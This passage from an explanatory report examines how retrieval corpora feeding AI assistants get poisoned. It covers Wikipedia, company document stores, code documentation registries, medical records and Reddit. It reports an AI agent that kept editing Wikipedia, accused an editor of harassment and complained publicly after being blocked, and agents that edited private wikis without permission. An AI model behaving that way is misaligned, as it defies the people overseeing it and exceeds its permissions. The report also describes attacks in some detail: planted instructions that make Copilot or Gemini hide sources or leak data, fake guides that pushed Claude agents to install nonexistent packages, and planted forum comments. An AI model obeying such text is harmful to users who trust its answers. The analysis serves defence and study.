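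The November guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes, did not cover adding a machine-written paragraph to an existing article. According to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), more than 40 editors took part in the discussion that led to the March rule, and most supported it. One reason was workload. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming editors. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the rule's two exceptions, which let editors use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and to translate articles from another edition.

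A rule like this mainly affects honest editors. Someone who plants a false claim about lead is already breaking the sourcing rules, and another rule won't deter them. But the rule does let moderators remove text without proving it false, if they can show that a machine wrote it.

Machine-written text is easy to catch when the editor was careless. The quick-deletion rule applies to pages that contain, for example, a chatbot's remarks to its user or references that cannot exist. Catching it is much harder without such signs, and a high score from an AI-text detector isn't enough for quick deletion, as 林 explains. Under the March rule, style alone is not a reason to reject someone's work, because some people naturally write like language models. Editors should consider whether the text follows the content policies and look at the person's recent edits, according to heise online's *Wikipedia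 bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Moderators therefore still have to check the source to catch a well-written falsehood with a real citation.

Researchers at Princeton University found that about 5% of roughly 3,000 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 were machine-written. Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles (5.8%) created in Wiki Education's programs since 2022, according to hapticpaper. Pangram seems to raise few false alarms, at least on student writing, because it flagged none of Wiki Education's student work from before the release of ChatGPT.

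Neither figure measures poisoning. Some of the articles in the Princeton sample promoted businesses or political interests, but others covered harmless subjects, and people may have used a model only to help with the wording. Both samples consist of new articles, so they leave out any machine-written sentences people have added to the millions of existing articles, where an attacker would have more to gain.

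### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions) began editing English Wikipedia under the account name TomWikiAssist. The agent used Anthropic's Claude model and was run by a technology executive, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* lists the agent's new articles on "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight".

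Patrollers recognized the style and flagged it on 6 March. When they asked, the agent admitted it was an AI agent. One editor posted a string of characters designed to make Claude-based systems stop, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor tried this about a week later, but it had no effect, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then accused the editor of harassment and complained on a blog about how it had been treated.

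The March rule didn't exist yet, so Lebleu blocked the account under an older rule that requires approval for bots. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* notes that editors discussed at length how to handle the case. The older rule dates from a time when bots were easy to spot because they made huge numbers of edits, but this agent worked at a human pace.

Patrollers caught the agent within days, which is mildly reassuring about new articles, but the case is a weak test of resistance to poisoning. The Wikipedian calls the article on Long Bets a competent summary, and there is no sign that the agent was trying to plant falsehoods, so the patrollers only had to recognize machine writing. The agent also made no effort to hide. ForkLog reports that Lebleu called this fortunate and said that others have an interest in staying hidden.

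A less open account, HermeneuticMind, appeared within two weeks. On 19 March, editors reported that it was making machine-written edits to a range of articles, ignoring warnings and disguising its network address. They blocked it too. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said it had discovered, while investigating a partial outage, that OpenAI's agents had edited some of its non-public wikis without permission. Those edits show that an agent may edit a wiki even when nobody has set out to attack it, though they couldn't have poisoned a public corpus.

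Somebody detected all of these cases. Nobody has measured how long planted machine-written edits survive on Wikipedia. The direct method would be to plant some, which both the dump study's researchers and Zhang and colleagues ruled out as unethical. A less intrusive study could run a detector over old versions of articles and record when each suspicious passage appeared and disappeared. This would measure how long machine-written text survives in general, and somebody would still have to identify the false passages.

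Some machine-written text stays on Wikipedia for a while. When the detector Pangram flagged work by students in Wiki Education's courses, the machine-written text had sometimes been in the article before the student started editing.

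## Adding documents to private and specialist knowledge bases

Many of the experiments described so far gave the attacker write access to the corpus. An outsider usually can't add a file to a company's shared drive, but quite a few people can get text into the company's knowledge base, including some who don't work there.

### Who can add text

Suppose the Veldry's maker runs an assistant that searches its shared drive, support tickets, email and technical documentation.

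| Writer | How the text gets in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Employee or contractor | Saves a file to the shared drive | An intern's memo reports a lead test that never took place |
| Customer | Sends a support ticket or a review | A ticket claims that support staff confirmed the jug removes lead |
| Supplier | Sends a data sheet | The cartridge manufacturer exaggerates its lead results |
| Outside sender | Emails an employee or shares a document | A stranger sends a forged laboratory report |
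| Contributor to software documentation | Proposes a change to a public guide | A guide tells programmers to install a malicious package |

Noma Security, a security company, showed in 2025 that outsiders could get text into a private index. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* reports that a shared Google Doc, a calendar invitation or an email was enough to plant text in Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant for businesses. When an employee later ran a search, the assistant could retrieve the planted text, follow the instructions in it and leak company data. Noma was demonstrating data theft, so its test is weak evidence about false answers. But the sender needed no company login and could have sent a false claim instead.

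Customers and suppliers could presumably do something similar, although few published studies test those routes. In hospitals, clinical notes are another route. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* lists them among the texts that could carry planted instructions into a medical system, and describes this risk as often more pressing for deployed retrieval tools than poisoned training data.

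### How an assistant widens a document's reach

If an intern saves a false memo about the Veldry to a shared folder, perhaps three colleagues will open it, and they will probably see the intern's name. An assistant that searches the folder puts the memo in the same index as the laboratory's reports, and may return it to anyone with permission to read it. Its answer may combine the memo and a laboratory report in one paragraph, and a reader who doesn't open the citations can't tell which sentence came from the intern.

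Security researchers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad permissions uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. The intern has no authority to write the sales director's briefing, but the assistant might write it from the intern's memo.

A false answer can also end up in a new document. If the director pastes it into a plan and saves the plan to the drive, the assistant will index the claim again, now under the director's name. The intern can then delete the memo, and the claim will remain in the index.

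### ConfusedPilot

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested an attack by an employee on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New ConfusedPilot Attack Targets AI Systems with Data Poisoning*, the attacker needs only basic access to the company's systems.

The researchers invented a company with three employees. Alice, a regional manager, wrote in a report that jacket sales had risen. Eve, who worked under her, wrote in a similar report that they had fallen, and shared it with Alice and with Bob, the sales director. When Bob asked about sales, Copilot gave Eve's version first, then added that Alice's report contradicted it and linked to both. The researchers count this as a failed attack because Bob would probably investigate.

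Eve then added a sentence to her report saying that the report took precedence over all other documents. Copilot now told Bob only that sales had fallen, and didn't mention Alice's report. Eve added another sentence, which got Copilot to leave out the citation as well.

ConfusedPilot is therefore partly a prompt injection attack, since the added sentences were instructions to the model. The false figures alone did not displace the true ones. Another sentence the researchers tried described competing documents as outdated, much as CorruptRAG's passages do, but it also told Copilot not to use them, so we can't tell whether calling the true report outdated would have been enough by itself.

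Copilot picked up the planted files quickly. With 100 genuine documents on the subject and one false one, its answer changed after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 false documents, the change took 406 seconds. Copilot stopped using deleted files after about 42 seconds on average, whereas some AI search services reuse saved web pages for a day or more. The short delay after deletion limits the damage once someone removes a false file, but Eve could also add her report ten minutes before a meeting and delete it soon afterwards.

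The study gives no success rate, so we don't know how reliably the attack worked. In the replies the study prints, Copilot combines Alice's revenue figures with Eve's percentages, an error that could be Copilot's or the researchers'.

### What vendors have changed

SPARK Lab, the research group behind the study, says on its web page *ConfusedPilot* that RAG systems built on other models have the same problem. It advises companies to audit and segment their data and to use Prompt Shields, a Microsoft tool that looks for planted instructions. There appears to be no public record of a Microsoft fix specific to this attack.

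After GeminiJack, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and fully separated the two products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. SC Media reports that Noma told Google about the flaw in June 2025 and that Google resolved it by November. Google has not disclosed the technical details. Gavish (2026), writing on behalf of Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that prompt injection is not a problem one can solve and move on from.

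These measures mostly concern planted instructions, and Eve's first report contained none, only false sales figures.

### Software documentation

Programmers increasingly use AI agents that look up documentation before writing code. Some get it from public registries that outsiders can contribute to. One registry, Context7, let anyone with a GitHub account register a software library and attach rules for using it. It then passed those rules to coding assistants unfiltered, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes. Context7's developer, Upstash, published a fix in February 2026.

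A month later, Mickey Shmueli tested a similar registry, Context Hub, and described the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. Shmueli wrote two false guides for programmers, one for Plaid and one for Stripe, both payment services. Each guide included instructions to install an extra package that didn't exist. An attacker could later publish malicious code under the package's name, and it would run on the computer of anyone who installed it.

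Three sizes of Anthropic's Claude model each built 80 small projects, half from each guide. The guides also told the agent to add the package to the project's standing instructions, a file that later AI sessions read.

| Model | Put the package in the code | Put it in the standing instructions | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku (smallest) | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
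| Opus (largest) | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

Larger models did much better, but they didn't always leave the package out when they warned about it. In some sessions, Sonnet warned about the package but still listed it among the project's requirements. Opus never put the package in the code, but in 15 of its 40 Stripe projects it wrote, for future sessions, that the project required the package.

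The test favoured the attack, because Shmueli had told the agent to follow the setup steps in the documentation. Shmueli also develops LAP, a competitor of Context Hub. The guides were served from a local copy, so the test doesn't show whether Context Hub's maintainers would have accepted them, though they might have. SC Media, summarizing a report by The Register, quotes Shmueli as saying that the maintainers approved documentation quickly and that the project's public code showed no evidence of automated scanning for suspicious packages.

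Ye, Su and Qian (2025) explain in *ImportSnare* why retrieval makes this kind of attack more practical. Malicious packages have long existed in public repositories, but few programmers came across them, and language models tend to recommend a handful of popular packages. Asked 100 times to complete a line of code that loads a machine-learning package, DeepSeek-v3 chose the same one every time. After the researchers planted altered manuals in the corpus, models recommended the attacker's package more than half the time for popular libraries such as matplotlib. The attack still works only if a programmer installs the suggested package without checking it.

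### Planted code examples

Software documentation often includes example code, which an attacker can poison without giving the model any instructions. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) assume that the attacker takes a passive route, contributing to a public code collection that a company later copies into its own store.

The attacker starts with a correct code example, such as a function that lets users download a file. They remove the safety check that stops users from requesting files outside the permitted folder, then describe the function as secure in its comments. The attacker chooses the weakness and plants at most one example per task, without knowing exactly how programmers will word their requests.

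Gadey and colleagues planted 85 such examples among 12,053 genuine ones, so the planted examples made up 0.7% of the store. An attack counted as a success only if the system retrieved the planted example and the model's code contained the chosen weakness. All 85 examples ranked in the top three for their requests, so an attack failed only when the generated code lacked the weakness. The three models reproduced the weakness in 80% to 93% of cases. With CodeGuarder, a defence that adds security advice to the prompt, the rates fell to between 40% and 71%.

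The planted code may not have caused all of these weaknesses. Gadey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 62% of C programs written by language models had vulnerabilities even without retrieved examples. But those models were not reproducing a specific weakness that an attacker had chosen, so their tendency to write vulnerable code probably explains only some of the attack's successes. The store was also small, though PoisonedRAG's results suggest that a larger one might not be much harder to poison.

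### Medical literature and records

A medical system that indexes preprints (papers that journals haven't yet reviewed) can pick up false research from outside. In early 2024, a team that included Osmanovic Thunström, of the Swedish research organization Chalmers Industriteknik, invented a disease called bixonimania. The team described it in two blog posts and two preprints, and chatbots later presented it as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine. It isn't clear from this whether a given chatbot had retrieved the papers or trained on them.

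Poisoning a hospital's own records is harder to do unnoticed, because models often correct obvious medical errors. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler changes. The test systems compared a patient's scan with stored scans and gave the model the reports on the closest matches. The attacker added 40 altered scans, less than 1% of the store. Tiny changes to the pixels made each scan resemble a group of others, so the system would retrieve it for many patients. A language model rewrote the accompanying reports, keeping the changes within the range of genuine medical doubt, for example by making a finding sound less urgent.

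Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly answered 67.4% of true-or-false questions on one set of chest X-rays. Retrieving genuine cases raised this to 89.6%, and the planted cases lowered it to 77.9%, so the attack cancelled about half of the benefit. On a second set, accuracy fell only from 37.8% to 36.8%. This one-point difference means little because the figures without an attack are averages over more than one retriever.

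True documents also help counter false ones in medicine. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models documents about common health questions. False documents made the answers much less accurate, but the models could remain accurate when they also received a helpful document. A well-stocked medical library is therefore partly protected on common questions, but probably less so on a rare disease with only two papers about it.

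### Access controls

A private knowledge base has protections that a public wiki lacks. Fewer people can write to it, and employees usually log in under their own names, so the system can record who saved each file. An employee who plants a false report also risks being fired, which is a stronger deterrent than losing a Wikipedia account.

However, many of these controls only determine who may read a document. SharePoint can stop Eve from opening the payroll, but it doesn't check whether her sales figures are correct. Xu and colleagues treat the confidentiality of a store and the integrity of its contents as separate problems. Of the 135 works they survey, they count 42 that are mainly about attacks that poison the store, and only four that are mainly about defences at that stage.

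A company can use logs to identify Eve, but only after somebody doubts the answer and traces it to her file. Limiting who can add or edit documents is more useful. This can work for a hospital that indexes only its own approved guidelines, but it hardly works for an assistant that searches every employee's files and email. RoyChowdhury and colleagues add that large companies often set permissions incorrectly.

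The tests described above were all demonstrations by researchers. A company that caught an employee poisoning its assistant might well keep quiet about it, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such poisoning is rare.

### Compared with public wikis

| | Public wiki | Company store | Public code documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add text | Almost anyone | Employees, and outsiders whose messages or files the software indexes | Anyone with an account, sometimes after a maintainer approves it |
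| Who may notice a false claim | Any reader or editor | People with access to the file | Maintainers and programmers |
| What a trace leads to | A public edit history, often with a pseudonym | Usually a named employee, but perhaps a false email address | A public history, often with a pseudonym |
| Who gets the false answer | Anyone who asks a system that uses the wiki | Staff, and customers if the assistant serves them | Programmers who use the documentation |

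An attacker who can already write to a company's document store has some advantages over a wiki editor, because no volunteers check changes to the shared drive and there may be only one accurate document on the subject. An attacker outside the company would usually find the wiki easier to poison.

A false claim in a company's knowledge base usually reaches fewer people, but it can still do serious harm. Bob may be the only person who sees Eve's figures, but he decides whether the company closes its operations in the region. Insecure code can harm many more people than the programmer who receives it, who may copy one example into software that thousands of customers use.

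## Posting on forums and question-and-answer sites

Anyone with an account can post about the Veldry on a forum, but a search will probably not return a new post among its first few results. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech avoid much of this difficulty in the attack described earlier, WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), which adds a comment to a page that searches already return. It works because research agents keep retrieving the same few forum pages for different questions on a topic.

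### Recurrence

The recurrence of a page is the share of questions on one topic for which an agent retrieves that page:

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R_A(q)]

Here Q is the set of questions, |Q| is the number of them, u is the page's address, and R_A(q) is the set of addresses that agent A retrieves for question q. The sum runs over all the questions in Q. Suppose people ask 11 questions about water filters, and an agent retrieves the same forum thread for seven of them. The thread's recurrence is 7/11, or about 64%. One comment about the Veldry in that thread could reach the model for all seven questions. Recurrence doesn't measure how highly the thread ranked or whether the agent used it.

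Zhang and colleagues measured recurrence with 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps, brunch in Detroit and how to cancel Comcast's Xfinity internet service. They chose topics where people often want other users' advice and where manipulation could be profitable. They counted pages from eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia and Quora, as user-generated content.

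| | STORM | Co-STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-generated share of all retrieved addresses | 18.7% | 16.7% | 23.4% |
| Reddit's share of the user-generated addresses | 66.1% | 70.7% | 53.7% |
| User-generated pages retrieved for at least two questions on a topic | 163 | 54 | 40 |
| Topics with at least one such page | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

Recurrence varied a lot by topic. STORM retrieved 48 recurring user-generated pages about cancelling Xfinity but only one about weight-loss supplements, probably because health authorities and similar sites filled the results. Of Co-STORM's 54 recurring pages, 37 also recurred for STORM, so a comment on one of those pages could affect both agents. But all three agents used the same Google-based search service, and an agent with another search engine might retrieve different pages.

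The questions were also less varied than the total suggests. They consist of 16 starting questions and ten rewordings of each by GPT-5.1, and in seven of the 11 topics every question is a version of the same one. Differently worded searches for the best brunch in Detroit would probably return some of the same pages. The results are good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know a user's exact wording, but weaker evidence that one page can influence questions that ask for different things.

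### Open-edit and append-only sites

Reddit is append-only, so users can add comments but can't rewrite what others have written, as they could on an open-edit site like Wikipedia. An angry customer's post about lead in water from the Veldry would therefore stay in the thread beside the planted comment, and other users could reply that the planted comment is false.

Position matters more on an append-only site. A comment near the top of a thread is more likely to appear in a search snippet and to remain when an agent cuts off a long page. On Reddit, other users' votes affect the order of comments, so an attacker only partly controls where the text appears.

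Many forums don't fit either category exactly, because people can edit their own posts. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a thread that appeared to be a request for advice about cholesterol. After several people had replied, its author added a link to an app. A moderator deleted the thread because they believed the app's makers had started it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is closer to a wiki because users can edit one another's posts.

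### The WARP experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran the questions through STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, with GPT-4o-mini writing the reports. They first recorded which user-generated pages each agent retrieved without an attack, and chose the one retrieved most often for each topic as the target. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a short text promoting an invented product or business. Whenever an agent's search returned the target page, the researchers' software added the text to the search result before the agent received it. The researchers never posted the text on the live web.

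In one run, researchers added 12 words about an invented restaurant to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report listed the restaurant alongside real ones, described it as highly recommended, and cited the thread.

In the main experiment, the researchers added texts of about 13 words to snippets about twice as long. They altered one page per topic, then three pages, then every page that the search returned from one community, usually a subreddit (a forum within Reddit with its own subject and moderators).

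| Agent | What the researchers altered | Exposure | Report cited an altered page | Report named the item | Named the item, if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One page | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Co-STORM | Three pages | 66.1% | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| Co-STORM | Whole community | 66.7% | 66.7% | 40.7% | 61.0% |
| STORM | One page | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| STORM | Three pages | 87.5% | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
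| STORM | Whole community | 90.3% | 72.9% | 51.4% | 56.9% |
| OmniThink | One page | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink | Three pages | 78.7% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| OmniThink | Whole community | 86.4% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

With one altered page, the attack on Co-STORM succeeded in 30.7% of runs (60.6% × 50.6%, as given earlier) and failed in about 69%. In 39.4% of runs, the search did not return the altered page, and in another 29.9%, the agent received the text but left the item out of its report. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but in the detailed results, that range is the share of reports that name the item among runs in which the agent received the text.

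Altering three pages instead of one made the attack more effective against every agent. With STORM and OmniThink, this was mainly because exposure became more likely. With Co-STORM, exposure rose only slightly, and most of the gain came from exposed reports naming the item more often. Altering a whole community helped further only with STORM. OmniThink received the text more often but named the item less often than it did with three pages. It passes on only the passages closest in meaning to each section of its report, which probably filtered out much of the extra text. An attacker who posts the same recommendation all over a subreddit is also much more likely to attract a moderator's attention.

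### How far the results favour the attacker

Zhang and colleagues chose their target pages by watching the agents' own searches for the same questions. An outsider trying to influence a commercial agent can't see its searches and would have to guess which pages to target from ordinary search results. The snippet test is also realistic only if the search engine includes the planted comment in its snippet. The engine selects which 25 words to show, and a thread may contain hundreds of comments.

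The overall percentages also seem to leave out the two supplement topics, where the agents hardly ever retrieved a page the researchers had chosen to alter. STORM's one-page figures are exactly consistent with a total of 143 questions, the number left after subtracting the 33 about supplements. If those 33 count as failures, the share of STORM's reports that named the item falls from 37.1% to about 30%.

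GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a current one might well be less easily misled by a single comment. Earlier experiments found that better models resist plain falsehoods when other passages contradict them. But no page in these search results contradicted the planted text, because the restaurant was invented and nobody else had written about it. To detect the falsehood, a stronger agent would need to look up the name and notice that only one forum thread mentions it. Current agents can do this, but nobody has repeated the experiment to measure how often they do.

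### Full threads and longer texts

An agent that reads the whole thread also reads the planted comment. To test this, the researchers obtained complete Reddit threads from an archive and added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic. The median thread was about 1,000 words long, and the planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved.

| | STORM | Co-STORM | OmniThink |
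|---|---|---|---|
| Named the item, three snippets altered | 45.8% | 40.9% | 32.8% |
| Named the item, three full threads altered | 30.7% | 18.8% | 18.3% |
| Named the item if exposed, three snippets altered | 52.4% | 61.9% | 41.7% |
| Named the item if exposed, three full threads altered | 40.6% | 52.5% | 29.7% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the full-thread results with those for one altered snippet and find only a modest drop, or none for Co-STORM. The comparison with three altered snippets is fairer. It shows that, among reports that had received the planted text, the share naming the item drops by 9 to 12 percentage points. Full threads weaken the attack, but even when the planted comment is a tiny part of the material, 30% to 53% of exposed reports name the item, depending on the agent. The end of the thread is also the least favourable position for the attacker. Co-STORM's exposure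 fell from 66.1% to 35.7% for unclear reasons, and this accounts for most of the decline in its overall rate.

The researchers tested different text lengths on the Xfinity topic, again with snippets. These are the shares of exposed reports that named the invented cancellation service:

| Length of planted text | STORM | Co-STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 words | 42.9% | 15.4% | 25.0% |
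| About 13 words | 66.7% | 72.2% | 50.0% |
| About 21 words | 88.9% | 100% | 50.0% |
| About 131 words | 76.2% | 100% | 50.0% |

One ordinary sentence had the full effect, and a longer text brought no clear benefit. These figures are imprecise, though, because the topic has only 33 questions. In the main experiment, a text of about 13 words on the same topic got the service into 41.2% of Co-STORM's exposed reports, compared with 72.2% here. Slight differences in wording, or chance, can evidently change the result by about 30 percentage points.

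Hal Triedman, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that a short text is especially convincing to a language model when it closely resembles the question. This fits the earlier finding that copies of the question rank very high in a fixed collection. GPT-4o-mini was given 80% of each topic's questions when it wrote the planted texts, so these texts probably matched the questions better than most real comments would. The paper gives no separate results for the remaining 20%.

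### Which topics are vulnerable

When Co-STORM received the planted text, it named the invented brunch restaurant in 88.9% of reports and the invented dating app in 72.7%. It named the invented product in only 14.3% of reports that compared a Roomba with a Dyson, perhaps because a question about two specific vacuum cleaners leaves little reason to mention a third. The agents were also less likely to name the invented cryptocurrency. Most topics had only 11 questions, so small differences between topics mean little.

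Exposure was nearly absent on the two supplement topics, but a second experiment shows that the risk for health questions depends on the substance. Zhang and colleagues ran it after moderators of a supplements forum reported that sellers there were already trying to manipulate AI answers. They collected 460 questions from Reddit posts about compounds with little formal evidence behind them, mostly peptides and drugs that people take in the hope of living longer. The planted text imitated a user who had been disappointed by one compound and had switched to another, which did not exist.

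The text reached Co-STORM for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports (10% of the total) named the invented compound. Among exposed reports, 46.5% named it, close to the share in the main experiment. Because the questions came from Reddit posts, a search may have returned Reddit threads for them more readily than for questions people ask elsewhere.

These compounds are data voids, subjects on which little or no reliable text exists. A comment on such a subject has few good sources to compete with, and an agent can make it look better supported than it is. In one report, an agent cited real review figures showing that 19% of users had found a drug ineffective, then used a single planted comment to claim that some of those users had switched to the invented compound.

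The Veldry would be in a similar position if only its maker had written about it. A jug that several laboratories had tested would be a harder target, as would a general question about which filters remove lead.

### Gemini and OpenAI

Zhang and colleagues could not insert text into the search results of commercial agents, so they only counted the sources that those agents cited. For the same 176 questions, Gemini Deep Research cited 5,157 sources, of which 623 (12.1%) were user-generated, and OpenAI Deep Research cited 748, of which three (0.4%) were. Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity in its answers to 19 questions.

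Gemini therefore looks much more exposed to forum comments than OpenAI's agent. But OpenAI's agent may have read forum pages without citing them, and its reports cited only about four sources each, compared with Gemini's 29. Both companies have released newer systems since this test.

Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, asked AI search systems about politics in Japan and the United States. The systems often cited sources that outsiders could easily add content to, but their answers tended to reflect those sources poorly. A high share of forum citations may therefore overstate how much forums affect the answers.

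The share can also change within days. According to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), the tracking company Promptwatch found that Reddit made up 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations from 18 July to 7 August 2026, but 0.52% in mid-August. Over the same period, citations of Reddit fell by 31% in Google's AI Mode and by 11% in its AI Overviews. Promptwatch suspects that ChatGPT changed how it selects sources, but has not ruled out a fault in its own data collection. If the drop is real, an attacker who had spent months building Reddit accounts to influence ChatGPT would have lost most of the benefit in about a week.

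### Posting on Reddit

The WARP results hold only if the planted comment stays up until the search engine collects it. If only half of such comments lasted that long (a hypothetical figure), the 30.7% success rate for Co-STORM would fall to about 15%. No published study has measured how long planted comments last on Reddit, but there is some indirect evidence.

Reddit does not ban text written by a language model. According to TBPN Digest's *Steve Huffman on Reddit onboarding new users, AI bots, human verification* (2026), Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, says the site allows labelled bots, bans automated accounts that pretend to be human, and lets people post text they wrote with ChatGPT, leaving each community to decide whether to object. An attacker who posts by hand from an ordinary account therefore breaks no site-wide rule merely by using a model, but may still break the rules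 against spam and coordinated manipulation.

Individual subreddits can be stricter. For *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) examined more than 300,000 subreddits and found that rules about AI were still uncommon. The number of these rules more than doubled between July 2023 and November 2024, as AIhub reports, and larger subreddits were more likely to have them. Such rules are hard to enforce. The 15 Reddit moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing* (2023) had no foolproof way to detect machine-written text and relied on rules of thumb.

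A short planted comment is even harder to recognize, because somebody who recommends the Veldry in a thread about water filters may just own one. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that a moderator can't forbid people to recommend a restaurant just because the comment might poison a language model. When the researchers tested defences, software that looks for odd wording did not reliably detect planted snippets either.

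Reddit therefore also looks at how accounts behave. Its software checks for suspicious signals when someone creates an account, and uses language models to find coordinated promotion. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reports that the software caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026. Users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier. Volunteer subreddit moderators still made more than 52% of all removals in the second half of 2025.

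Reddit removes 25,000 spam items a day, but these numbers don't show what share of all spam that is. A 13-word comment from an established account is probably among the hardest items to catch.

Removal may also come too late to keep a post out of AI answers. Shanzila Ahmed runs an agency that tries to get brands into those answers. In the Bloomberg report republished by The Star, Ahmed said that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's posts within a day after they were created, and that Reddit had since taken some of them down. Ahmed has a commercial interest in making the service sound effective, but the account fits the evidence that AI search services collect pages quickly and reuse saved copies. Some of the agency's customers also run their own subreddits, where the person who posts the promotion decides whether it stays up.

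The clearest example of machine-written comments going unnoticed is a persuasion experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich. They used AI-run accounts to post 1,783 comments on r/ChangeMyView over about four months without telling its users, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. iAfrica quotes the researchers as saying that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. The subreddit's moderators said they learned of the experiment only after it had ended. The comments argued about users' opinions and did not promote a product, so the experiment is better evidence that people fail to notice machine-written prose than that they fail to notice advertising.

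### Votes

Reddit users can vote comments up or down, but voters, like moderators, often can't tell whether a confident claim about lead is true, so votes don't reliably push bad advice towards the bottom of a thread. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of misinformation on Reddit in which Giulio Corsi and colleagues found that well-organized communities policed themselves more, while others consistently upvoted material from unreliable sources.

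Votes don't seem to filter out machine-written text either. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector on comments posted in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. Comments it classed as machine-written scored about the same as human ones, and in a few cases higher.

An attacker can also try to buy votes or cast them from fake accounts. Reddit cancels 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*, but nobody outside the company knows how many it misses.

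### Machine-written text on Reddit and Quora

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best comparison of Reddit and the general question-and-answer site Quora. The researchers trained a detector on text from 12 language models, then ran it on 982,440 Reddit comments and 245,131 Quora answers.

| Site | Classed as machine-written, January 2022 | Classed as machine-written, end of the sample | False alarms on older human text |
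|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% (July 2024) | 1.70% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% (October 2024) | 1.36% |

The figures for January 2022 are roughly what false alarms alone would produce, so there was probably almost no machine-written text on either site then. By late 2024, the detector flagged more than a third of new Quora answers, so any measures Quora took against machine-written answers in those years didn't keep them rare. The detector's training data included human text that a model had polished, so some of the flagged answers may contain a person's own knowledge in a model's wording.

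La Cava and colleagues also found little machine-written text on Reddit overall, though in individual months the share rose above 8% in one subreddit for teenagers and above 6% in r/askscience. Their method flagged only text it scored as almost certainly machine-written, so the true shares were probably higher.

Machine-written text has become much more common on the web since these samples ended. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a model had written or edited by August 2026. Reddit may have changed less. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared subreddits for practical advice with subreddits about hobbies, using text posted up to November 2025. The share of posts that were machine-written rose by 2 to 3 percentage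 points more in the advice subreddits, but comments showed no such difference. The comparison would miss an increase that was equal in both groups, and it leaves out text that moderators had already deleted.

Neither of these Reddit studies could have detected a typical WARP comment, a 13-word recommendation of fewer than 100 characters. La Cava and colleagues examined only comments of at least 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, and Ibrahim and Zaki excluded anything under 200 characters.

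A false answer about the Veldry might last longer on Quora than on Reddit, because Quora appears to tolerate machine-written answers, but an agent would probably find it less often. In the WARP measurements, Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated URLs for every agent, while Quora, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok and Medium together supplied 6% to 9%.

### Stack Overflow

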